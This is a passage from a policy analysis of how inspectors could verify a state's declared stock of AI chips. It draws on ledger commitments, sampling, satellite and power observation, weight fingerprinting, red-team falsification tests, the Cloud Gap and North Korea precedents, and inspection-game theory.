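This is a cryptographic commitment. If the company arranges the entries in a tree of digests, it can also reveal one entry without revealing the rest. The inspector needs only about 20 additional digests to check that the entry was in a ledger of a million chips.

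A commitment prevents later rewriting but doesn't ensure that the first entry is true. If a company made 100,000 chips and entered 90,000, the false ledger would pass the check every time. The company could also record the other 10,000 in a second ledger that it never committed to.

Commitments force a state that plans to lie to choose its false story early. Suppose that in March the factory commits to a ledger showing 90,000 chips, and in June the inspector obtains a foreign supplier's record of enough memory for 100,000. If the factory then claims that it scrapped 10,000 chips in February, it has to explain why the March ledger has no such entry. Without the commitment, it could have added the entry after learning of the supplier's record. The inspector should collect commitments before revealing which foreign records are available, because a state that knows which ones the inspector has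 can write its ledger to match them.

### When a supplier state colludes or stops publishing

Foreign records are independent only if the foreign government or company won't help the declaring state cheat. If China is the declaring state, its main suppliers of chips, memory and lithography machines are in places with close ties to Washington. They have little reason to help Beijing hide chips, though some might exaggerate its purchases if Washington pressed them to. If the United States is the declaring state, an inspector working for China would have good reason to treat Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands as one group that might lie together, because all three rely on American military support. Beijing would also find it very hard to obtain records from Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory.

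A supplier's address does not reliably show who controls the company. Asia Times reported that the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker had freely exported Nvidia's most advanced chips. Employees can also act against their own company. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The charges are unproven, but an inspector would still want delivery records from the component makers as well as from the company that sold the servers.

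Some governments would help but don't have the information. After Gigabyte traced the rack, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers so that his officials could monitor them, according to The Rakyat Post. Other governments have the information but keep it confidential. In April 1995 a member of parliament asked the British government which Western companies had supplied Iraq with materials for biological weapons. The minister replied that the government didn't normally comment in detail on what UNSCOM had told it about companies (Hansard, 1995). A treaty would need to require supplier states to give such records to inspectors, even if the public never sees them.

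The declaring state can also withdraw data it now publishes. It could merge the codes for servers and laptops, or stop listing imports by country. Officials might have a legitimate reason, since statistics offices often hide figures that would reveal one company's business. The partner's records would still exist, but in the Malaysian case they are the ones showing only $0.6 billion.

A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring each party to keep publishing the relevant codes at the level of detail it used before negotiations. If a party stops anyway, the inspector should give the missing figure a range wide enough to include the largest hidden flow consistent with the remaining records. Otherwise a state could appear more compliant by publishing less.

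## Count chips and observe facilities directly

Foreign records contain little about the chips a state makes for itself, and the state can stop publishing its own records. To learn how many chips it makes or holds, inspectors may have to count them in person or observe the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, because they need access rather than new technology. But the declaring state owns the buildings, employs the guides and usually knows when inspectors are coming, so it can falsify a careless inspection almost as easily as its own records.

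### Counting in chip plants

Chips are easiest to count before they leave the plant that finishes them. Final testing is probably the best point, because each processor is already packaged and the test shows whether it works. An inspector who can watch the testing line, in person or by camera, can count individual chips and should get within a small fraction of 1% of the line's output. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's Blackwell sales was about 15% below the company's figure.

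The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of US and Soviet missiles, is a precedent for on-site monitoring. American inspectors permanently monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. They only had to examine vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so monitoring the gate would not be enough, and inspectors would need to be inside the factory, where the chipmaker has manufacturing secrets it won't want them to see.

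The plant could probably hide chips most easily by overstating its defect rate. Suppose it processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips each, and half of the 600,000 chips work. If the plant reports that 55% failed, it can declare 270,000 good chips and keep another 30,000. The inspector can prevent this by making the plant store its rejects, which should then number 330,000. If the 30,000 working chips are among them, they make up 9% of the pile, and retesting 50 rejects at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the plant has removed them, the pile will be 30,000 short unless the plant replaces them with dead chips. Manufacturers often disable the faulty parts of a partly working chip and sell it as a weaker model, so the treaty would have to define what counts as a reject.

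A plant count also covers only the plants inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart describe the supply chain as narrow and suited to monitoring, which is certainly true of the plants that fabricate advanced processors. Packaging and testing need less specialised buildings, so a state could move some of that work to an undeclared site. To guard against this, inspectors should count wafers leaving the fabrication plant as well as chips leaving the testing line. A complete plant count, together with an export record the state can't alter, would determine domestic deployment in the earlier three-quantity example.

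### Sampling racks in declared data centres

Plant monitoring cannot count chips made before it began. To verify those, inspectors have to draw entries at random from the state's register and check that each chip is the listed model and in the listed location. They could not do this for a million chips, but a small sample is enough to catch large falsifications.

Suppose a fraction f of the entries are false. One randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all true with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability that n checks find at least one false entry is therefore

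1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the entries are false, 59 random checks find at least one with 95% probability. The size of the register hardly matters, so 59 checks work about as well for 1,400,000 chips as for 10,000. Smaller falsifications take many more checks:

| Share of entries that are false | False entries among 1,400,000 | Checks needed for 95% probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 140,000 | 29 |
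| 5% | 70,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 14,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,400 | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false entry. If the inspector misses half of the false entries checked because the fakes are good, a register that is 5% false behaves like one that is 2.5% false, and the inspector needs 119 checks instead of 59. The checked entries must also be drawn from the whole register. Checking 59 chips in one rack is quick but tests little beyond that rack.

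Sampling the register tests only whether its entries are correct. It can catch a state that lists a chip at a monitored site but uses it for prohibited work elsewhere. It reveals nothing about undeclared sites, however many checks the inspector makes, because the inspector can sample only chips that are on the register.

### Why the inspector must choose the sample

The formula no longer applies if the state chooses which racks to show, because the state can leave out every false entry. Nvidia's assurances about its customers' data centres raised the same question of who had selected the sites.

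Even a fair draw fails if the state learns too early which entries were selected. A sample of 59 from a register that is 5% false will contain about three false entries. With a week's notice, the state could pass the check by putting about three chips in the right racks, even if 70,000 are missing. The inspector should therefore announce the selection at the last moment, and the treaty should forbid any movement of chips at the chosen sites until the check is over.

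The state may suspect that the inspector is choosing racks to spy on a particular company. To avoid this, the two sides can choose the racks together. Each side commits to a secret random number using the hash method described earlier, then both reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the entries. The draw is random as long as at least one side picks its number at random. A party that sees the other's number first could still refuse to reveal its own, so the treaty should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

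### Following random chips from factory to disposal

Inspectors can check whether a state has declared all its chips by using a list compiled independently of the state, and monitoring a chip plant can provide one. To track random chips, as Baker and colleagues propose, an inspector could record the identity of every chip that leaves the plant's testing line, later select some at random, and ask the state to present them. If the state has scrapped a selected chip, it would have to show that an inspector witnessed the destruction.

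By the sampling formula, if the state presents all n sampled chips, the inspector can be 95% confident that the missing share is below about 3/n. Finding all of a sample of 300 from a production run of 1,000,000 would put the limit at 1%, or 10,000 chips. Lowering the limit to 1,000 chips would take a sample of about 3,000. The sample can include hidden chips that the state never registered.

The state must not know in advance which chips the inspector will ask for, or it could divert the others. Tagging a few chosen chips at the factory would therefore be a mistake.

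The method also covers only chips made under observation. At recent growth rates, those chips would make up more than half of the stock within a year. But if an agreement slowed production, older chips might make up most of the stock for years.

### Copied serial numbers

All of these checks depend on knowing that the chip in the rack is the chip on the list. A serial number on a label isn't enough to establish that. According to testimony on chip smuggling, smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers before inspections, so an inspector who only compared labels with a list would have found no discrepancy.

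Someone can also remove genuine chips after an inspector has seen them, and a single visit can't rule this out. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips. According to the report, the chips passed an inspection by server-equipment companies in data centres abroad before someone dismantled the systems and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such reports "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

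One proposed remedy is to identify each chip by a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer puts in it. The inspector sends the chip a new random number to sign, and a server with a copied label can't produce the right signature because it lacks the key.

The same key can help locate the chip, because the inspector can time its replies to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply reaches a server within 2 milliseconds of its request, whatever holds the key is at most 300 kilometres from that server. The state can delay replies to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. They think this method would need new chips, or a second processor added to existing ones, and probably better tamper protection than today's chips have.

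Inspectors can visit several sites on the same day, so that the state can't show the same chip at two of them. They can run a standard calculation on a chip to see whether it is as fast as its label suggests. Between visits, the inspectors' own seals and cameras can show whether anything has left the room.

### Authenticating the instruments

Seals and cameras remain in the state's building for months while the inspector is away. Before relying on a reading, the inspector needs good reason to believe that it came from the right instrument and that nobody has tampered with the reading or the instrument. Arms-control specialists call this authentication. The state, in turn, worries that the instrument may be sending out company secrets.

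Random selection can help each side check equipment that the other supplies. Suppose the inspector supplies ten identical cameras, one of which contains a hidden transmitter. If the state installs one at random and takes the other nine apart, it has only a 10% chance of missing the transmitter. If the state builds the cameras, the inspector can pick the one to install and take the rest apart.

A camera can sign each image with its own key, which lets the inspector detect any later change. But the signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. Someone who controls the room could fill a rack with empty cases, or run heaters so that a power meter shows the expected load. Using instruments that measure different things is safer, because a fake that looks right to a camera may draw the wrong amount of power.

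Baker and colleagues include power meters and taps on network cables among their layers of verification. They expect states to be able to circumvent the layers that rely on such devices, or on security features inside the chips, until much more research is done. Verification will probably have to rely more on human inspectors and interviews at first.

### Observing buildings, cooling and power from outside

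Inspectors have no cameras they can authenticate inside a hidden data centre, so they often have to start looking for it from outside. Satellite photographs can show the size of a building, its cooling equipment and the electrical substation next to it, and heat sensors can show whether the cooling is running. Analysts use this evidence to estimate how much power the site can use, and then how many chips that power could run.

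The result can easily be wrong by a factor of two even when nobody is cheating. Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site could run about 71,000 H100e. A Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts but is rated at about 2.5 H100e, so a site full of Blackwells could hold 125,000 H100e. The two sites might look much the same from outside. The evidence about Amazon's data centres described earlier was similarly imprecise, giving a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million chips.

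The state can't alter a foreign satellite's photographs, but it controls much of what they show. A state that wanted its stock to look large could build cooling towers for an empty hall. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 140 megawatts, which would be conspicuous at a single site. A state that wanted to hide them could spread them over 100 buildings, each using 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory might use. Chips in storage use no power but still count toward the stock.

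For these reasons, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main layers. The images are probably most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Many of the best commercial satellites belong to American companies, and US law allows the government to restrict what they photograph. Anyone inspecting the United States would therefore be safer using satellites that another country operates.

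### What clauses against interference protect

Arms-control treaties often protect this kind of observation. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each side use its "national technical means of verification", mainly satellites and other sensors operated from outside the other's territory. Each side agreed not to interfere with these means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Later US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, including New START, had similar clauses.

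In a chip treaty, a clause like this would make it a violation to blind or jam a satellite, or to disguise a data centre's heat. An inspector could then object without first proving that the building contained undeclared chips. But the 1972 clause did not require either side to change its normal construction practices. Data centres normally have roofs, so a state could keep its chips indoors without violating a similar clause. If it built a data centre underground, the parties would probably argue about whether it did so to save on cooling or to hide the site.

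A chip treaty could go further by requiring the state to help. The INF Treaty let each side ask the other to open the roofs over certain mobile missile launchers and display the missiles for satellites. A chip treaty might let an inspector ask a declared data centre to shut down half its load for an hour, and check whether the heat fell as expected. This would test the estimate of the site's power use, though the inspector would still have to find out which chips were using the power. The clause should also name commercial satellites, since analysts now depend on them and they might not count as "national" means.

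### How samples contradicted North Korea's declaration

In 1992, inspectors in North Korea obtained physical evidence that the state could not reconcile with its declaration. North Korea had told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when it obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and took samples of plutonium and nuclear waste. Laboratories abroad then analysed the material.

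One isotope of plutonium served as a clock. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock restarts whenever someone purifies the plutonium. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the number of years since separation is approximately

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of 0.05 means that about one year has passed, and a ratio of 0.157 means about three. The samples from North Korea pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, whereas a single separation should have given them all the same date. The IAEA also found that the plutonium North Korea had presented didn't match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation. It concluded that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium, but could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

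North Korea filed its declaration before the laboratories analysed the samples, and it apparently did not expect them to learn so much from traces of dust. It could still have amended its papers at that point, but it could not change the ratio of isotopes already on the equipment. To make the evidence fit the declaration, it would have had to replace the contaminated equipment and make new waste with the right composition.

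The IAEA then asked to visit two sites that American satellite photographs had linked to undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The samples had shown that the declaration was false, but the inspectors never got the access they needed to find out how much plutonium was missing.

### The claim that published model weights reveal the training chip

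AI chips don't contaminate a building in this way, but they may leave traces in the models made with them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed such traces in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026. He found that six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same four companies matched the older Hopper generation.

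A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before training, software fills them with random-looking numbers generated from a single starting value called a seed. The software divides this work among the chip's processing units, so the number of units affects where each number ends up. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, repeats a simplified example from the analysis. With 48 units, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40, the same three numbers go to positions 1, 41 and 81.

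Hopper chips have 132 of these units, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version. Some weights hardly change during training, such as those reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that reproduced these weights.

The evidence about how the weights were first generated seems strong. A physical Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A Hopper chip reproduced none of them, though it reproduced the surviving rows of an older DeepSeek model. DePue also tested 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and his results matched the disclosures every time. Some disclosures could be false, but it is hard to see why false ones would match his results.

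Independent confirmation is still limited. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he hasn't named them. It also cites a 14 November analysis by New Runtime, which found that the public code came with data for only five sets of weights and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. An AMD chip with about half its units switched off can also produce the same layout. DePue ruled out this explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

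DePue's report treats the match as evidence, but not proof, that the model was also trained on Blackwell chips, because a company could generate the first weights on one chip and train the model on another. He was less careful in a post quoted in Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), where he called his evidence "conclusive". Fernholz points out in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the chips could also have been in an offshore data centre. Under the MIRI draft, chips in Malaysia would count towards Malaysia's stock, so the match alone doesn't justify adding chips to China's.

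The analysis gives only a rough chip count. Unemployment Labs works out how much computation each model needed from its size and training data, then assumes a training time and an efficiency. Its best estimates for five models add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwell chips. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives about 12,000, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000, so the estimate seems to differ between versions of the report. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers say they are not confident in these numbers. Adding the five estimates may also count the same chips twice if DeepSeek trained its two models one after the other. Even 12,000 Blackwells would be only about 30,000 H100e, less than 5% of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025.

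The traces are useful to an inspector mainly because the companies probably didn't know about them. Like the dust at Yongbyon, the traces date from before anyone had a reason to remove them, and the companies can't take the models back because so many people have downloaded them. But a company that reads the analysis could generate its next model's initial weights on a different chip. A match in a model released before 12 November 2026 is therefore better evidence than one in a later model.

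The method also needs published weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so an inspector of the United States would learn much less from it. Where weights are available, the method could supply information that is often missing from public sources. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of the models it examined.

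### Estimating chips from AI usage

Analysts can also estimate how many chips a country needs for the AI work it does. ChinaTalk tried this for China, covering uses such as chatbots, business software, video generation and surveillance. It estimated that running finished models would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Because chips are sometimes idle, ChinaTalk assumed they were busy 55% of the time, which implies about 431,000 H100e. It added 128,000 for training new models, for a minimum of about 558,000.

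To estimate the whole stock from this minimum, ChinaTalk assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million chips. Nobody outside the companies knows the right percentage, and the result would be 5.6 million at 10% or 1.9 million at 30%.

This last step may also count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle part of the time. If 20% is the share of all chips working at a given moment, the calculation should divide only the number of working chips by 20%. That number is 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training, if ChinaTalk's annual training total is spread evenly over the year. The stock would then be about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's figure.

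ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is close to the 2.7 million that the author's colleague reached by counting shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. The two did not share their results until both had finished, but the author warns that the agreement may be a coincidence. An inspector shouldn't give the agreement much weight, because a different but reasonable utilisation rate would have removed it. Both figures may also include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

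Some of ChinaTalk's inputs come from companies that the Chinese government could influence. ChinaTalk bases its training estimate on the computing time that DeepSeek disclosed for one model, and adds 50% because it suspects Chinese companies of understating such figures. For business use, it starts from OpenAI's figures for American customers and assumes that Chinese companies use 40% as much as American ones. Beijing can't change OpenAI's figures, but the 40% is a guess that Chinese companies could influence by publishing lower usage figures.

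Chips that are switched off don't show up in usage, so usage is better for setting a minimum than for estimating the whole stock. If China declared 400,000 H100e while its companies were visibly doing work that needed 558,000, the inspector could ask where the rest of the computing came from. China might truthfully answer that the companies rented chips abroad, and the inspector could check this against the foreign data centres' records. A declaration of 1,400,000 H100e would pass the same test even if the true number were 1,500,000.

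## Test the system with a red team that falsifies all the data together

An inspector with foreign records, plant counts and satellite images still doesn't know how many chips a determined state could hide. Past treaties offer limited guidance. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures among the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements, but those systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Undiscovered violations wouldn't appear in that record. Earlier, weaker systems repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, as in Iraq.

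The inspector can get better evidence by simulating cheating. A red team plays the declaring state, hides some chips and produces the most convincing false data it can. Analysts then try to tell the false data from honest data. Because the organisers know how many chips the red team hid, they can measure how often the analysts catch the cheating.

### Running the test

The organisers begin by inventing a state and writing a full set of true records for it, including the ordinary errors that honest records contain. They then proceed as follows:

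1. They fix the quantity to hide, say 100,000 H100e.
2. They use the source-control table to list the records that the simulated state can alter or withhold, and those it can't reach.
3. The red team chooses the false data set that it thinks the analysts are least likely to detect.
4. The organisers mix the false data sets with honest ones and give them to analysts who don't know which are which.
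5. They repeat the test with other quantities and other combinations of independent channels, and plot the probability of detection against the quantity hidden.

The red team's main task is to keep the records consistent. Reported production has to fit the deliveries of memory and wafers, after allowing for manufacturing losses. Exports have to fit the importing countries' records, and a company's revenue has to fit its chip sales and prices. The chip register has to match any list of serial numbers that inspectors made at the plant. All of these records must also be consistent with the figures the state published in earlier years, which the red team can't change if someone abroad has copies.

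The red team should know the analysts' methods and how large a discrepancy they tolerate, since a real state would probably learn both. It shouldn't know which chips or sites the inspector will draw at random. The organisers need at least one version of the test for each party. When the United States is declaring its stock, the red team can rewrite Nvidia's accounts but not TSMC's. When China is declaring, the team can rewrite Huawei's and Cambricon's records but not SK Hynix's delivery records. A harsher version would also let the team rewrite one foreign supplier's records, since that supplier might collude with the state.

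The organisers should prepare the honest data sets as carefully as the false ones. If the honest files contain typing errors and missing months while the red team's files are tidy, the analysts may learn to identify false files by their tidiness, which won't help them against a real state. Each analyst should also write down what looked wrong, so that the organisers can tell good reasons from lucky guesses.

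Estimating the curve reliably takes many files. If analysts would catch a given falsification 64% of the time, a test with 20 such files would measure that rate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and a test with 100 files would reduce the error to about 5. Few teams could produce hundreds of convincing national accounts by hand, so it makes sense to have a computer search for the least detectable false figures and reserve the human red team for a smaller number of complete files.

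The test could understate or overstate a real state's ability to deceive the system. A real state has more time and expertise than a red team, and may think of something the red team didn't. But it also depends on people such as customs officers, who could talk to journalists or show the wrong version of a ledger. The red team only imagines these people, so its test leaves out those risks.

### Why random errors make the test too easy

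Simulating the cheating with random errors instead of using a red team can be misleading, as a small model shows. Suppose the invented state holds 1,500,000 H100e. It declares exactly that number if it is honest and 200,000 fewer if it cheats. The inspector averages four party-controlled estimates, each with a standard error of 100,000, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the declaration by more than 1.645 standard errors. This gives an honest state a 5% chance of a false alarm (the next section discusses how to choose this rate).

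If the errors are normally distributed and centred on the true stock, no random draws are necessary, because the detection probability has a formula:

detection probability = Φ(h/s − 1.645)

Here h is the hidden quantity, s is the standard error of the average, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The answer depends heavily on how the tester treats the four estimates:

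| Assumption about the four estimates | Standard error of the average | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent errors around the true stock | 50,000 | 99% |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 79,000 | 81% |
| Errors with a correlation of 1 | 100,000 | 64% |
| State shifts all four to match its declaration | 50,000–100,000 | 5% |

In a simulation with independent errors, this cheating state would almost certainly be caught. Even with the errors correlated as strongly as possible, so that the four estimates are worth only one, the simulated chance of catching it is 64%. The actual chance is 5%, the same as the chance of wrongly flagging an honest state.

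Correlation between errors, however strong, cannot reproduce the last row, because the estimates in the first three rows still centre on the true stock. In the last row, the cheating state makes them centre on the stock it declared.

### Adding, losing and misjudging a channel

Now let the inspector ignore the party-controlled estimates and compare the declaration only with independent channels. Assume that each channel measures the whole stock with a standard error of 100,000, that their errors are independent, and that the state can't alter them. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The probability of an alarm is then:

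| Hidden H100e | No channel | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 5% | 13% | 17% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 26% | 41% | 53% |
| 200,000 | 5% | 64% | 88% | 97% |
| 300,000 | 5% | 91% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Suppose the organisers prepare 1,000 files, half from an honest state and half from one that hides 200,000 H100e. With no independent channel, about 25 honest files and 25 false ones set off the alarm, so the analysts can't use an alarm to distinguish false files from honest ones. Adding one independent channel raises the number of false files caught to about 319, and adding a second raises it to about 441, with the same 25 false alarms.

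The first channel therefore makes the largest difference when the hidden stock is large, but even three channels would usually miss 50,000 H100e, which could matter a lot under a strict treaty. Making channels more precise would help more than adding others of the same quality. Halving one channel's error to 50,000 is as good as having four channels with errors of 100,000 each.

An inspector who knows a channel is lost moves one column to the left. Losing one without noticing is worse. Suppose the inspector averages two channels, but the state has secretly gained control of one and makes it match the declaration. The gap between the average and the declaration is then only half the hidden quantity, and the chance of catching 200,000 falls from 88% to 41%. An inspector using only the honest channel would catch it 64% of the time.

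The inspector can get some protection against a corrupt channel by testing the two channels separately, with a stricter threshold for each so that the total false-alarm rate stays at 5%. This test would catch the 200,000 about 53% of the time if one channel is corrupt, but if neither is corrupt, the detection rate would be 77% instead of 88%. Which method is better depends on how likely the inspector thinks it is that the state could gain control of a channel, and a red team can help the inspector estimate this.

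These assumptions are optimistic, because most real channels measure only part of the stock and several may share a source of error, such as the number of memory stacks per chip. Analysts can use the errors of their own channels instead, but they would have to measure them on data the state hadn't falsified.

### What inspectors missed in the Cloud Gap test of 1967

The US government once ran a test much like this with real nuclear weapons. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency set up Project Cloud Gap in 1963 to examine whether proposed arms-control measures would work in practice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. Its largest exercise, FT-34, tested whether inspectors could confirm that a country was destroying nuclear weapons and handing over the uranium and plutonium inside them. The final report, the US Arms Control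 and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), is now declassified with some deletions.

Twenty-six inspectors followed 40 real weapons and 32 fakes through four government plants between June and October 1967. Nearly all were serving military officers with experience in nuclear weapons or chemistry. The inspectors worked in teams of two or four, with four levels of access. At the lowest, they could weigh and measure a weapon and look at its exterior. At the highest, they could also use radiation detectors and study X-ray plates.

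| | Lowest access | Highest access |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real weapons correctly called real | 85% | 95% |
| Fakes correctly called fake | 3% | 62% |
| All correct calls | 48% | 80% |

The 48% score doesn't show how badly the inspectors did on the fakes. An inspector who called every object real without looking would have scored 56%, since 40 of the 72 were real. Team size made little difference. The rules may partly explain the low score, because they required inspectors to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for thinking otherwise. The organisers had also designed the fakes to pass at particular levels of access. They expected nobody to spot one at the lowest level, so the 3% did not surprise them.

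The laboratory tests are closer to the problem of chip accounts. Inspectors had to check the purity and composition of the recovered uranium and plutonium in the host's laboratories, with the host's equipment. Plant staff falsified the result in 187 of the 504 sample operations, and they coordinated the falsifications. In the plutonium tests, for example, they made one analysis show a false purity and then altered a second to agree with it.

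The inspectors correctly identified seven of the 187, or about 4%. The similarity to the 5% in the simulation with no independent channel is a coincidence, because the 5% was an assumption. Inspectors may also have had suspicions that didn't count, because in the uranium tests, at least, a team got credit only if it named both the false sample and the method of falsification.

For the last week, the organisers brought in three professional scientists, each a specialist in one of the techniques, but they detected nothing. By then the plant staff had become better at falsifying results. Most of the seven successes came from broken equipment or mistakes by laboratory staff.

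The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the host could make the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, look up to 5% higher than it was, but that skilled analysts would probably catch anything larger. It recommended that inspectors analyse the material in a laboratory under their complete control. In a chip treaty, independent tests of a chip's performance would serve the same purpose.

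Honest mistakes also caused discrepancies. The inspectors compared the weight of the weapons going in with the weight of the parts coming out, and for one batch the two differed by 3%. The causes included inaccurate scales, differences in how plants kept records, and inspectors' errors. A 3% error in a stock of 1,500,000 H100e would be 45,000 H100e, about the quantity that the simulated channels could hardly detect.

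Inspectors with more access also saw more classified information, from 34 items at the lowest level to 112 at the highest. In a paper exercise after the field test, experts who received information equivalent to watching the whole disassembly identified every fake, but providing that information would have revealed the full design of the host's weapons. A chip company also has secrets to protect, so a red-team test should record both how much each additional channel improves detection and what it reveals about the company.

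Later exercises have mostly addressed this second problem. In 2009 Norway and the United Kingdom practised monitoring the dismantlement of a mock weapon, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state. France and Germany organised similar exercises at Jülich in Germany in 2019 and 2022. These exercises were mainly meant to test whether inspectors could follow a weapon through dismantlement without learning how to build one, so they provide less evidence than FT-34 about coordinated falsification.

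It is unclear whether anyone has published a red-team exercise on chip accounts. The checks in earlier sections, such as Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia's shipment count, test whether analysts can estimate chip stocks from data they assume to be honest. FT-34 took about 43 person-years of work, most of it in the field. A chip exercise that used only documents would probably take much less work, and could start before any treaty exists.

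### How often to check, and whether to announce it

A detection curve shows how likely the inspector is to catch the state if the state cheats and the inspector checks. Whether the state will cheat depends on how often it expects a check and on what it would gain or lose. Game theorists have studied this question since the 1960s, originally for arms control, using models called inspection games.

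*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from quality control, where faults are accidental and nobody is trying to hide them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) applies the idea to data that the inspected party can manipulate to conceal its actions, and works out the case of material accounts like the chip balance.

A simple example has two choices on each side. The state complies or cheats. The inspector either runs an expensive check against independent records or only reads the declaration. Suppose for now that the check always catches a cheater and that reading the declaration never does. Each cell below gives the inspector's payoff and then the state's, on an arbitrary scale:

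| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inspector checks | −1, 0 | −4, −15 |
| Inspector only reads | 0, 0 | −10, 5 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the state does best by complying, but then the inspector would rather not spend resources on checking. If the inspector stops checking, the state does best by cheating, and the inspector wants to check again. Each side therefore has to choose at random, with probabilities that make the other indifferent between its two options.

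Suppose the inspector checks with probability p. The state's expected payoff from cheating is then −15p + 5(1 − p), which equals the zero it gets from complying when p = 1/4. Suppose the state cheats with probability q. The inspector's expected payoff is −1(1 − q) − 4q if it checks and −10q if it doesn't, and these are equal when q = 1/7. In equilibrium, the inspector checks a quarter of the time, the state cheats a seventh of the time, and the inspector's expected payoff is −10/7, or about −1.43.

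The inspector can do much better by announcing the probability and committing to it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. If the state knows that the inspector will check 26% of the time, cheating has an expected payoff of −0.2, so the state complies. The inspector then pays only for the checks, and its expected payoff rises to −0.26. The inspector doesn't announce the dates or sites, which must remain unpredictable.

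Announcing the checks first works only if the state believes the inspector will carry them out. Once the state complies, the inspector is again tempted to skip the checks to save money. A treaty could remove this temptation by funding the checks in advance and letting both sides take part in the random draw, as in the earlier method for choosing racks.

The game uses the red team's detection curve because no real check catches every cheater. If a check succeeds with probability d, the inspector must check with probability at least 0.25/d to deter the state. For a hidden stock of 200,000, one independent channel gives d = 0.64, so the inspector must check at least 39% of the time. With two channels, d rises to 0.88 and the minimum falls to 28%. This assumes that a false alarm has no consequences for an honest state, for instance because a second look clears it. With no independent channel,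 an honest state and a cheating one face the same chance of an alarm, so no amount of checking deters cheating.

A real state also chooses how much to hide. If a small hidden stock is useful and hard to detect, the state may do best by hiding a little every year. Organisers should therefore include small hidden quantities in the test, even if the treaty's drafters worry mainly about large ones.

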